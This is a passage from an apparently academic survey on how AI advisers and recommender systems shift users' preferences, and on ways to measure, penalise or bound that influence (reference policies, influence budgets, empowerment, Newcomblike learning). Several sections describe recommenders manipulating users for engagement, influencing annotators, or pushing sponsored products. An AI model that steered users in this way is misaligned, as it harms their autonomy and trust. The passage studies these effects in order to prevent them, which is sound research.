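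The correspondences are loose, because they assume that the system can infer the user's preference state from what it observes, that everyone's preferences change by the same rules, and that the training data cover the situations the system will meet. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the judgements of many people in different states of mind, with weights that nobody chose. Also, paid annotators often compare the answers instead of users, and the system's direct incentive is then to influence the annotators.

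### Do initial preferences have authority?

Since the formal structure doesn't settle which preferences should count, the designer needs an argument. The case for the user's initial preferences has three premises:

1. The adviser works for the person who asked for its help.
2. What she wanted when she asked defines what counts as help.
3. Approval that the adviser has itself produced cannot justify producing it.

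The third premise explains what is wrong with converting Bob to conspiracy theories. His later enthusiasm does not justify the conversion, because the system would have produced it whether or not the theories were good for him. But this premise only rules out some later preferences and gives no reason to defer to earlier ones.

The second premise has to provide that authority, and it is weaker. People go to therapists and teachers partly in order to change, so their initial preferences may include a wish to be different. Which preferences count as initial also depends on the arbitrary matter of when the user started using the adviser. If the runner had installed the app in June, after her running club had converted her, her love of racing would have counted as initial. Parfit's *present-aim theory*, on which a person should act on the aims she has now, avoids this arbitrariness. Carroll and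 colleagues link it to initial reward, but suggest that it may fit better if the adviser makes a new plan at each step from the user's current preferences. An assistant that did this would push the poet while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy, but it would also accept any change it had already caused.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a further difficulty for the second premise. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and can change what they care about most. Paul argues that people cannot work out beforehand what such an experience would be worth to them, so the usual method of comparing expected values doesn't apply. If racing is even a mild case of this, the table's 0 for racing under the runner's initial preferences means much less than it appears to.

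### Does later approval justify the change?

Experience can inform people and also change the standard by which they judge, and their approval afterwards does not show how much each contributed. Paul's argument may seem to favour the later self, because the converted runner has tried both kinds of running and so knows more about them, and the better-informed judgement should prevail. This reasoning is plausible when a teacher introduces a pupil to a difficult book. But it would also justify indoctrination, because an indoctrinated person has also experienced both lives and is also glad of the change.

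Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a nudge that manipulates her preferences could pass this test, and proposed that she should approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues, who report the exchange, see unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition. Racing passes Paul and Sunstein's test because the runner prefers it after her preferences change, but it fails Pettigrew's because she did not prefer it before.

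The stricter condition rules out unwanted indoctrination, but also the education of people who don't yet see the point of it. Diana's trainer fails it as well. Separating these cases requires looking at how the change came about, for example whether the adviser gave accurate information, whether the user could have stopped, and whether she knew what the adviser was trying to do. None of the eight objectives takes these facts into account. They depend on what the user's various selves think of the results, so they cannot distinguish a runner who came to love racing from one who was misled into it if both end up with the same preferences. A designer could write a different $U$ that penalised deceptive recommendations, because the trajectory includes the adviser's actions, but she would first have to identify which recommendations are deceptive.

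Pettigrew also has a theory for people making such decisions for themselves, which takes a weighted average of their different selves' values instead of requiring those selves to agree. If the runner's initial preferences get a weight of $w$ and the racer's get $1-w$, steady running scores $10w$ and racing scores $20(1-w)$, so racing is better if $w$ is below two thirds. The theory allows for compromise, but somebody has to choose the weight. The threshold also depends on the scale. If the racer used numbers twice as large for the same enjoyment, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans.

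### Wanting to want something else

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish he didn't, and the runner may get nothing out of racing but wish she did. One could let these second-order preferences decide, on the grounds that they express what a person stands for, while her first-order preferences are only what she happens to feel. The adviser could then help the smoker lose his craving and leave Bob alone.

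The dynamic-reward MDP can express such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions evaluate actions and states but not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to allow this. If the steady runner valued becoming a racer at 12, racing would score 12 by her initial preferences (12 for the change and nothing for the weeks themselves), while steady running would score 10. All three standards in the earlier table would then favour racing, so the app could justifiably recommend it.

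The proposal works less well when the second-order preferences change too. If the steady runner would hate to become a racer and the racer is delighted to have become one, their second-order preferences also conflict. People who believe conspiracy theories commonly want to go on believing them. Second-order preferences therefore settle the question only if the adviser has not shaped them, or if they stay the same before and after the change. They can also be poor guides. Someone who has absorbed other people's contempt for her tastes may wish to lose those tastes, and it isn't obvious that an adviser should help her do so.

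Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) treats such wishes differently. A student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't yet fully say why it is worth loving, because the class is meant to help her see that. Callard argues that the student can still be acting rationally. Her reason is *proleptic*, meaning that it rests on a value she knows she grasps only in part. Coming to have the value is then something she does over time rather than something that merely happens to her.

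Carroll and colleagues describe both Paul and Callard as arguing that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. This doesn't fit Callard, whose book defends the rationality of one way of changing oneself. It also overstates Paul's position, since she allows people to choose such a change to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like.

If nobody could rationally choose to change their preferences, the adviser could never rely on a user's choice to do so. If Callard is right, the app has a reason to recommend races a runner doesn't yet enjoy if she has set out to become a racer, but not if she only asked to finish a half-marathon, even if she would end up with the same preferences either way. The app could ask her which she wants, and ask again from time to time whether she still wants to go on. Asking is safer than inferring an aspiration from her behaviour,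 but an app that gains from turning runners into racers could also learn to talk them into the aspiration first.

### Users who want two things at once

So far, the runner has had one set of preferences at a time. Many people have conflicting preferences at the same moment, and may not do what they would choose on reflection. These *inconsistent preferences* are a problem even if they never change, because "her initial preferences" no longer refers to a single set. An adviser that learns from behaviour will also tend to learn one side of the conflict better than the other. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people make many such choices, and that algorithms therefore learn what users react to more than what they value on reflection.

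Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it would take for the user to correct this herself. In his model, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. The algorithm maximises the total length of engagement. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she would listen to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10, but a session with the singer is worth 4 to her and a calm session is worth 5. An algorithm that measures only listening time will play the singer.

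Her deliberate side controls only whether she starts listening, so it has to refuse the singer often enough that he brings the algorithm less listening time than calm music does. If she accepts him with probability $f$, he brings $30f$ minutes on average, which is less than the 10 minutes from calm music only if she refuses more than two thirds of the time. This is harder if most other listeners do want the singer, because the algorithm then tries him on everybody first. In that case, her best way of showing she is different is to refuse him outright. She gives up 4 now to get 5 instead of 4 from then on.

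Whether this is worthwhile depends on her patience. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, refusing is worth $5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and giving in is worth $4/(1-\gamma)$, so she should refuse only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ recommendations, which must exceed

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_a$ is the reward from the tempting item and $r_b$ the reward from the better one. Here she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer were worth 4.5 to her, it would be 10. A user with a shorter horizon gives in every time, and her behaviour then serves the algorithm's objective instead of her own.

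This is easier if she can press a button to register disinterest, at a small loss to herself. Pressing it shows what kind of listener she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. If she loses 0.5 by pressing it, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to about 4.2. The button helps least with the most gripping content. If the singer were less gripping and kept her listening for only 12.5 minutes, the required horizon would be 2.3.

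These theoretical results assume that the user knows what each item is worth to her, that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves, and that her interests stay fixed during a session. Shirali also takes the deliberate side's judgement to be the user's true interest, which amounts to choosing a privileged reward. This seems reasonable for somebody who is trying to work. But the same woman may want to hear the singer in the evening, and an adviser that had learned to discount her impulses would then withhold something she really wants.

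## Measuring influence and setting limits on it

None of the objectives for dynamic-reward MDPs settles which of a user's preferences an adviser should serve. A designer can leave that question open and still limit how much the adviser influences the user. To do so, she has to measure the influence, preferably before anyone uses the adviser, and decide how much to allow.

### Influence as a difference between two policies

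If the runner's taste changes after she installs the app, the app may not be the cause, because her running club could also have converted her. Measuring influence means comparing what happens to her with what would have happened otherwise. Let $\theta_t^{\pi}$ be her preference state at time $t$ when the adviser follows policy $\pi$, and $\theta_t^{\text{ref}}$ her preference state under a *reference policy*, the adviser behaviour that serves as the standard of comparison. The adviser's influence is

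$$I_t = d\big(\theta_t^{\pi},\, \theta_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. When the preference state is a single number, $d$ can be the absolute difference.

Suppose the runner's liking for running, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 when she starts and 0.7 after some months with the app. With no advice, she would have trained alone, become discouraged and ended at 0.3. An app that picked sessions at random would have kept her training and left her at 0.6. The designer has set a limit of 0.2 on influence.

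| Reference | Her liking under it | Influence of the app | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.3 | 0.4 | Broken |
| Random advice | 0.6 | 0.1 | Met |

The app and the runner are the same in both rows, so only the choice of reference determines whether the app meets the limit. To meet it when compared with no advice, the app would have to let her liking for running fall to 0.5 or below, which is an odd requirement for a training app. A bad app that put her off running until her liking fell to 0.3 would also meet it, because its measured influence would be zero compared with no advice, though it would be 0.3 compared with random advice.

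Kanwal and Tran argue that the right reference depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some advisers, but they suggest comparing an educational adviser with a human tutor. They also concede that a no-intervention reference fails when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction, where a strict limit would prevent the adviser from helping. Choosing a reference therefore involves judging which course of development is acceptable.

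### Natural preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a baseline for measuring how recommenders change users' preferences. Ideally, they would compare a user with an "omniscient" version of herself, who could see and take in all the available content without anyone selecting it for her. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers instead use a recommender that shows items at random. They call the preference changes that occur under it *natural preference shifts*.

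"Natural" is not quite the right word for this, because a random recommender still draws on a catalogue that somebody chose, and random recommendations also changed people's interests in the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues reran. Random advice can even do harm. A random training app would sometimes tell an exhausted runner to do intervals, and if she came to dislike running as a result, her dislike would be a poor standard for judging other apps.

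Carroll and colleagues also use the user's initial preferences as a second reference, which they call very crude because it treats every change as suspect. Both references are examples of *safe shifts*, changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that either one describes how preferences ought to develop. Designers should investigate a recommender whose effects are far from the safe shifts, although it may turn out to be harmless.

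### Predicting shifts before deployment

Preferences under a recommender that nobody has used yet cannot be observed, so Carroll and colleagues predict them with a model of the user. The model learns from the records of earlier recommenders:

1. For each past user, the records contain the *slates*, or lists of items, that she saw and the item she picked from each.
2. A neural network reads the history so far and produces a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step.
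3. A *choice model*, which the designers fix in advance, turns those preferences and the next slate into a probability for each item.
4. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

The records don't include anyone's preferences, so the network has to infer how preferences change to predict later choices.

The designers test a new recommender in simulation. The recommender produces a slate, and the designers draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. Averaging many of these runs gives the expected preferences under the new recommender. The same procedure with random slates gives the natural shifts.

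Such a model learns how people respond to influence, which Kenton and colleagues saw as a danger. Carroll and colleagues use this knowledge to detect influence, but an operator who wanted to shift people's preferences could use the same model to find out how.

### Adding a penalty to the objective

Carroll and colleagues describe an item by a vector $x_t$ and the user's preferences by a vector $u_t$, and take the product $x_t^\top u_t$ as the value of the item to her. They measure the distance between the preferences a recommender produces and the reference preferences by

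$$D = \sum_t \mathbb E\big[\,x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{ref}}\,\big]$$

For each item the user picks, this measure takes the value she places on it and subtracts the value she would have placed on it with her reference preferences. If the reference is the runner's taste in March, an interval session after her conversion adds $5 - 2 = 3$.

An easy run after her conversion adds $3 - 4 = -1$, so $D$ can be negative, unlike a true distance. $D$ also reflects a change only if it affects the value of what the user picks. If the runner lost all interest in swimming and the app never suggested a swim, $D$ would stay the same.

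The recommender's objective is its usual engagement minus a multiple of $D$ for each reference. Collecting terms and rescaling turns this into

$$\mathbb E \sum_t \big[\,x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\,\big]$$

where $u_0$ stands for her initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for her preferences under random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. The penalty therefore amounts to letting the user's reference selves vote on each item alongside her actual self.

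A small penalty stops the app from converting the runner to intervals. Without one, intervals were worth 40.8 stars and easy runs 40. Giving her March taste a weight of $\nu_1$, and leaving out the random reference, adds $40\nu_1$ to the value of easy runs but only $20\nu_1$ to the value of intervals, so easy runs are better at any weight above about 0.04. But as with Mitelut and colleagues' agency term, a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty. If the scale went up to ten stars and she would come to rate intervals at eight, intervals would be worth 81.5 and easy runs 80 even at a weight of 1.

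#### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody knows the true preferences of real ones. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. All users started near 130 degrees. Those with preferences near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, chose less randomly and so engaged more. Under random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80 degrees. Recommenders without a penalty pushed them towards 270, and a recommender with a long horizon pushed much harder than a short-sighted one.

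The table gives each recommender's total engagement over a simulated history, valued by three sets of preferences. The penalised recommenders weighted all three equally.

| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
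| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement by showing people things they would otherwise have slightly disliked. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to both references. Its engagement fell by 30%, to below that of even the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommenders were also trained to maximise the sum, so their high scores on it show that the training worked, not that users were better off.

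These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. The penalty still worked in a more realistic test, where long-horizon recommenders learned entirely from a user model fitted to 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The penalised recommender reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one.

The model was less reliable for measuring harm. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than double the true 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right, at 15.15. It ranked the two correctly but made the unpenalised, manipulative recommender look much safer than it was. One likely reason is that a manipulative recommender produces histories unlike those in the records.

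### A total budget and a cap

A constraint, unlike a penalty, holds however much the adviser would gain by breaking it. Kanwal and Tran propose one that they call *bounded influence*. They define the gap between the adviser's policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_0$ at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

and allow a policy only if

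$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

The budget $B$ limits total influence over the period, and the cap $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any single step. This constraint allows some change, whereas the hard limit that Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew considered ruled out any loss.

The budget and the cap rule out different kinds of influence. Suppose $B = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.2$. An app that raised the runner's liking by 0.5 for two weeks would use the whole budget but break the cap. An app that raised it permanently by 0.1 would stay under the cap but use up the budget in ten weeks, after which it would have to undo the change. An early change therefore uses more of the budget than a late one, even if she ends up with the same preferences.

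The cap limits the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on how fast preferences may change. With a cap of 0.2, her liking could swing from 0.2 below the reference to 0.2 above it in a single week. A limit on speed would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next.

Using expected preferences can also hide influence. If the app had an even chance of raising the runner's liking to 1 or lowering it to 0.2, her expected liking would be 0.6, the same as under random advice, and the measured gap would be zero. The same would happen if the designer averaged over users and the recommender drove half of them to one political extreme and half to the other. Comparing the full range of outcomes would reveal both effects.

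A limit on the amount of influence applies equally to an honest argument and a lie that moves the user just as far. Kanwal and Tran address this by adding other constraints, including one that prohibits any increase in factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This partly accounts for how a change came about, but someone must judge what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran also leave the sizes of $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ open.

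### Inferring preferences that the adviser has shaped

Every one of these measures needs an estimate of the user's preferences, and an adviser has to infer them from behaviour that it has partly produced. The simplest distortion comes from what it offered. In Carroll and colleagues' choice model, the probability of picking an item is proportional to

$$(\text{share of the slate}) \times e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

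where a larger $\beta$ means less random choices. If 80% of the sessions on the runner's screen are intervals and she has no preference at all, she will pick intervals 80% of the time. On an evenly divided screen the same behaviour would mean that she strongly preferred them. An adviser that has stored its own slates can correct for this, provided the choice model is right.

Even a correct choice model may not be enough to infer the runner's preferences. Suppose she picks intervals from an even slate half the time. The app could believe that she is indifferent to them, or that she is equally likely to love or hate them. Both beliefs predict the same next choice. Longer histories usually help, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the right belief may be impossible to identify from choices alone.

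Earlier recommenders have also influenced the people in the records, so a prediction that starts from their present preferences includes that influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. In their tests, this method was somewhat less accurate than predicting future preferences from present ones.

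The records were unusually helpful because half the simulated histories came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. The network was therefore trained on some behaviour close to its reference. A company whose records all come from recommenders optimised for clicks has little evidence about natural shifts. It could get more by giving a random group of users the reference policy. This would show the average effect on behaviour, but not how any particular person would have changed under a different recommender.

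### What interventions reveal about bias

An adviser may also misread a user who misjudges her own experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer can detect such misjudgments. Their user repeatedly picks one of several options that each succeed with a fixed probability, and she learns from what she believes happened. The observer sees only her choices.

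With a *static* bias, the user misperceives outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose the runner correctly remembers 80% of her good interval sessions as good, but also remembers 40% of her bad ones as good. If half her interval sessions go well, she believes that $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ do. An unbiased runner would act exactly the same way if 60% of her interval sessions went well and her other options also succeeded as often as the biased runner believes hers do. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot distinguish the two runners, however many choices it sees. In their simulations, classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user were right half the time, no better than guessing.

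*Confirmation bias* makes a user more likely to misread a failure as a success when she expects success, so she can stay with a poor option for ever. An observer can detect the bias by making an option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives the option up while a biased one carries on. In the main simulation, forcing the user to take an option that always failed separated the two types almost completely after 16 rounds. A gentler version, in which the user chose freely and the observer made only that option fail, took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1. The bias in this test was extreme, since biased users perceived at least 99% of failures as successes.

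Forced failures don't reveal every bias. A user who has a static bias but never mistakes a failure for a success reacts to forced failures as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would detect other static biases, and whether observation alone can detect confirmation bias.

They also say that nobody should use the test on real users in this form. Sixteen failures in a row would drive people away. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and they recommend consenting participants, low stakes and genuine counter-evidence. With an adviser, a run of bad sessions may also change how much the runner likes intervals, which is the preference the test is meant to help measure. Even if the test finds a bias, it doesn't show whether the adviser caused it.

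### Keeping the user's options open

An adviser could avoid estimating a user's preferences by trying to keep many outcomes within her reach. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains an assistant to maximise another agent's *choice*, roughly the variety of states that agent can reach. The assistant could inflate a simple measure of variety by acting at random, so the paper's measure counts only the variety that remains once the assistant's own actions are known.

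*Empowerment* is stricter, because the outcomes must depend on what the person does. For a person who starts in state $s$, acts for $H$ steps and ends in state $S_H$, it is the mutual information

$$E(s) = I\big(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\big)$$

which measures how much her actions reveal about where she ends up. If the runner picks evenly among four kinds of training and each leads to a different level of fitness, her empowerment is 2 bits. If they all lead to the same level, it is zero. The original definition takes the highest value that any way of acting could achieve. Recent work mostly uses *effective empowerment*, which is based on how the person actually behaves.

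The appeal of this objective depends on an assumption about what people want. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that empowerment gives a lower bound on average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states, but few people's goals are like that. The runner, for example, gives up other things she could have done with her summer to prepare for the half-marathon.

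*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) responds with an assistant that maximises effective empowerment, using learned predictions of which states follow from the person's actions. The paper argues that this helps her reach the states she wants rather than all states. But the measure depends on how she actually behaves, so a runner who happily does an easy run every day has an effective empowerment of zero, because her actions never vary. If the assistant could change her tastes, it would raise its score by making her less settled, so the measure creates its own incentive to influence her.

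A person's options are also a poor guide to whether she is acting on her own values. After her conversion, the runner can still do every kind of session she could do before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, centres its definition of *situational empowerment* on a person's own values, and notes that she can lose it without losing any underlying capacity. An assistant that replaces her judgement of what matters with its own may disempower her even if it aims to help. Kanwal and Tran propose extending empowerment to beliefs and preferences, though they give no formula, so that an adviser unsure of what the user wants would also avoid narrowing what she could come to want.

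#### The cost to other people

An assistant that keeps one person's options open can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The paper measures the harm to a bystander as her empowerment under a reference assistant minus her empowerment under the trained one, so this measure also needs a reference policy.

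One study tested assistants in small grid worlds, where the assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued her own goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. In the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The bystanders couldn't adapt to the assistant, though real people might.

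These results suggest changing the objective rather than giving up on empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining the power of everyone affected into a total that is fair across people and over time. The objective also accounts for people's limited rationality and for what they know about the AI system's actions. All of this depends on a supplied model of human behaviour, so the difficulties of modelling users apply here too.

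#### A language model that stops at decisions

Computing empowerment directly is impractical for text, so *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) approximates it for programming assistants. The assistant should write the next piece of code when it is easy to predict, because typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program. When the code could go several ways, the assistant should stop and let her decide.

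The Empower method uses programs that people have already written. It picks a point in a program, has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows, and trains the assistant to suggest the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

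In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. In a separate test, another language model played the programmer. Its success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with assistants trained with Empower than with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

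The method needs no ratings, so it doesn't reward an assistant for flattery. But predictable code can still be important. Programmers may follow a common convention without noticing that it is a choice, and an assistant that always fills it in makes them less likely to notice. They can reject the suggestion, which limits the harm. The tests measured usefulness over short periods, not whether people kept more options or preserved their preferences.

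### Rewarding a recommender when people leave

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that limits a behaviour instead of a preference. It has two modules. PutIn gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. PutOut gains a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long. Neither module needs a reference policy or an estimate of what she values.

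Livella and colleagues simulated users who combine habit with planning, in proportions that vary from user to user. A short visit to the platform has an even chance of turning into a long one, and long visits have unpleasant after-effects. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender pursued only engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly developed addictive behaviour, while those for whom most content was harmless gradually left the platform.

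When PutIn and PutOut learned separately, more users alternated between the platform and healthier activities, but over time many left altogether, which a company would be unlikely to accept. Making PutIn learn more slowly helped, and so did letting both modules learn from every interaction. The recommender with the second change, called *paired-trained*, substantially reduced addictive behaviour in all the groups. It also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4. Livella and colleagues report that it reduced addictive behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but they acknowledge that the users were synthetic and that addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

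The design assumes that long sessions are bad for the user, which makes it a case of what the dynamic-reward paper calls privileged reward. This assumption is reasonable for compulsive scrolling but wrong for somebody who has chosen to watch a three-hour film. PutOut could also earn reward by showing people things they dislike, and only PutIn's opposing reward discourages this. Even with a limit on session length, a recommender could change what a user believes over a year of short visits.

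## Users who respond to the adviser's whole policy

A user responds to the adviser's overall behaviour as well as to the recommendation in front of her. She may know from experience, friends or reviews how it generally behaves, and she may choose or rate items to steer what it shows her next. The value of a single recommendation then depends on the policy that produced it. The modified-action MDP allows for such a user by letting the executed action depend on the whole policy, but her reaction can do more damage than the cases of constant adherence suggest.

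### The sponsored shoe

Suppose the training app also sells running shoes. It earns 1 if the runner buys a sponsored shoe on its advice and 0.6 if she buys another. It recommends the sponsored shoe with frequency $p$. She knows $p$ and follows the app's advice with probability $1-p$. When she doesn't follow it, she buys elsewhere and the app earns nothing. Its average income per recommendation is

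$$(1-p)\,\big[\,p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.6\,\big] = (1-p)(0.6 + 0.4p)$$

| $p$ | Her adherence | Value of recommending the sponsored shoe | Value of recommending the other | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The app earns most if it never recommends the sponsored shoe. But as long as the runner follows any advice, the sponsored shoe earns more per recommendation than the other shoe. A learner that treats her adherence as fixed therefore recommends it more and more often, until $p$ reaches 1 and the app earns nothing. Throughout, the app's records accurately show that she is following less and less advice and that the sponsored shoe is the better one to recommend to her.

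The slope of the income curve shows what the learner misses:

$$\underbrace{0.4\,(1-p)}_{\text{better-paying sales}} \;-\; \underbrace{(0.6 + 0.4p)}_{\text{lost trust}}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the two terms are 0.2 and 0.8. The learner estimates only the first, because changing one recommendation doesn't change her adherence.

An ordinary randomised experiment has the same fault. If the company tossed a coin before each recommendation, the runner would know only that half of them were sponsored, so she would follow half of each kind, and the sponsored shoe would come out ahead, 0.5 to 0.3. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a similar problem for self-driving cars. A company might compare careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days and find that careful driving is better, since other drivers don't know which style the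 car is using that day. If the cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut them off more often, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. A valid test for the app would give separate groups of users different values of $p$ and last long enough for each group to learn how its own version behaves.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues model such situations with a *Newcomblike decision process*, an MDP in which the transitions and rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

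In their simplified version, an agent takes only the closed box with probability $x$, and the predictor knows $x$. Taking one box is worth $10x$ on average and taking both is worth $10x + 5$, so taking both is always worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns $5 + 5x$ on average, which is highest when the agent never takes both. A learner that compares actions therefore ends up taking both boxes and earning 5, when it could earn 10 by always taking only the closed box.

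Their main theorem describes where such learners can settle. Let $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the environment responds to $\pi$. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if it only takes actions that are best given the policy itself:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_b\, q_\pi(b \mid s)$$

Suppose a learner's policy converges, the learner eventually picks only the actions it values most, and its value estimates become accurate for the limiting policy. That policy must then be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, because otherwise the learner would discover a better action and change its policy. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy and their usual convergence assumptions hold, including endless exploration.

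In the shoe example, $p = 0$ is not strongly ratifiable, because when the runner fully trusts the advice, recommending the sponsored shoe is worth 1 and recommending the other is worth 0.6. The only strongly ratifiable policy is $p = 1$, where she ignores all advice, so both recommendations are worth 0. An ordinary learner can therefore settle only on the worst policy available.

An app that stopped exploring might stay honest. Without endless exploration, the theorem requires only *weak ratifiability*, which means that all the actions a policy takes have equal value. A policy that always recommends the unsponsored shoe meets this condition because it takes only one action. But such an app is honest only because it has never learned what the sponsored shoe would earn.

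Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose that two brands pay equally well and the runner resists whichever one the app is known to push. If the app recommends brand A with probability $x$, she accepts a recommendation of A with probability $1-x$ and of B with probability $x$. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, recommends each brand half the time. A learner that nearly always recommends the brand with the higher estimate can't maintain an even mixture, so it keeps switching. In simulations of a similar problem, Bell and colleagues found that learners whose action probabilities change smoothly with their estimates reached the right mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly. They also constructed a three-action problem in which even these learners can't converge.

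#### Ways out

The learner could assign values to whole policies instead of to actions. An app that tried $p = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$ for long enough would record 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and would choose to be honest. Bell and colleagues suggest this approach but leave open whether it is practical. The learner has to wait for a reputation to form before it can judge a policy, whereas an ordinary learner can learn from every recommendation. If the app chooses between two recommendations in each of 20 situations, it has more than a million policies to consider, even if it never randomises.

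In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learner that scores choices by their worst expected result over a set of hypotheses. The learner chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. They mention users who adapt to a recommender's known behaviour as a motivation, but their prototype handles only problems with a single state and includes no human user. Planning for the worst case wouldn't be enough for the shoe app, which also needs a hypothesis that connects the user's adherence to its policy. If the app assumed only that adherence was between 0.2 and 1, the sponsored shoe would guarantee 0.2 and the other 0.12, so the app would still recommend the sponsored one.

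Disclosure can stop a user's response from depending on the adviser's whole policy. Suppose a regulator makes the app label every sponsored recommendation, and the runner always follows unlabelled advice but follows labelled advice only half the time. The sponsored shoe is then worth 0.5 and the other 0.6, however often the app recommends each. Because her response depends only on the recommendation she sees, an ordinary learner gets the right answer. This works only if she can trust the labels.

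### Stable and optimal solutions

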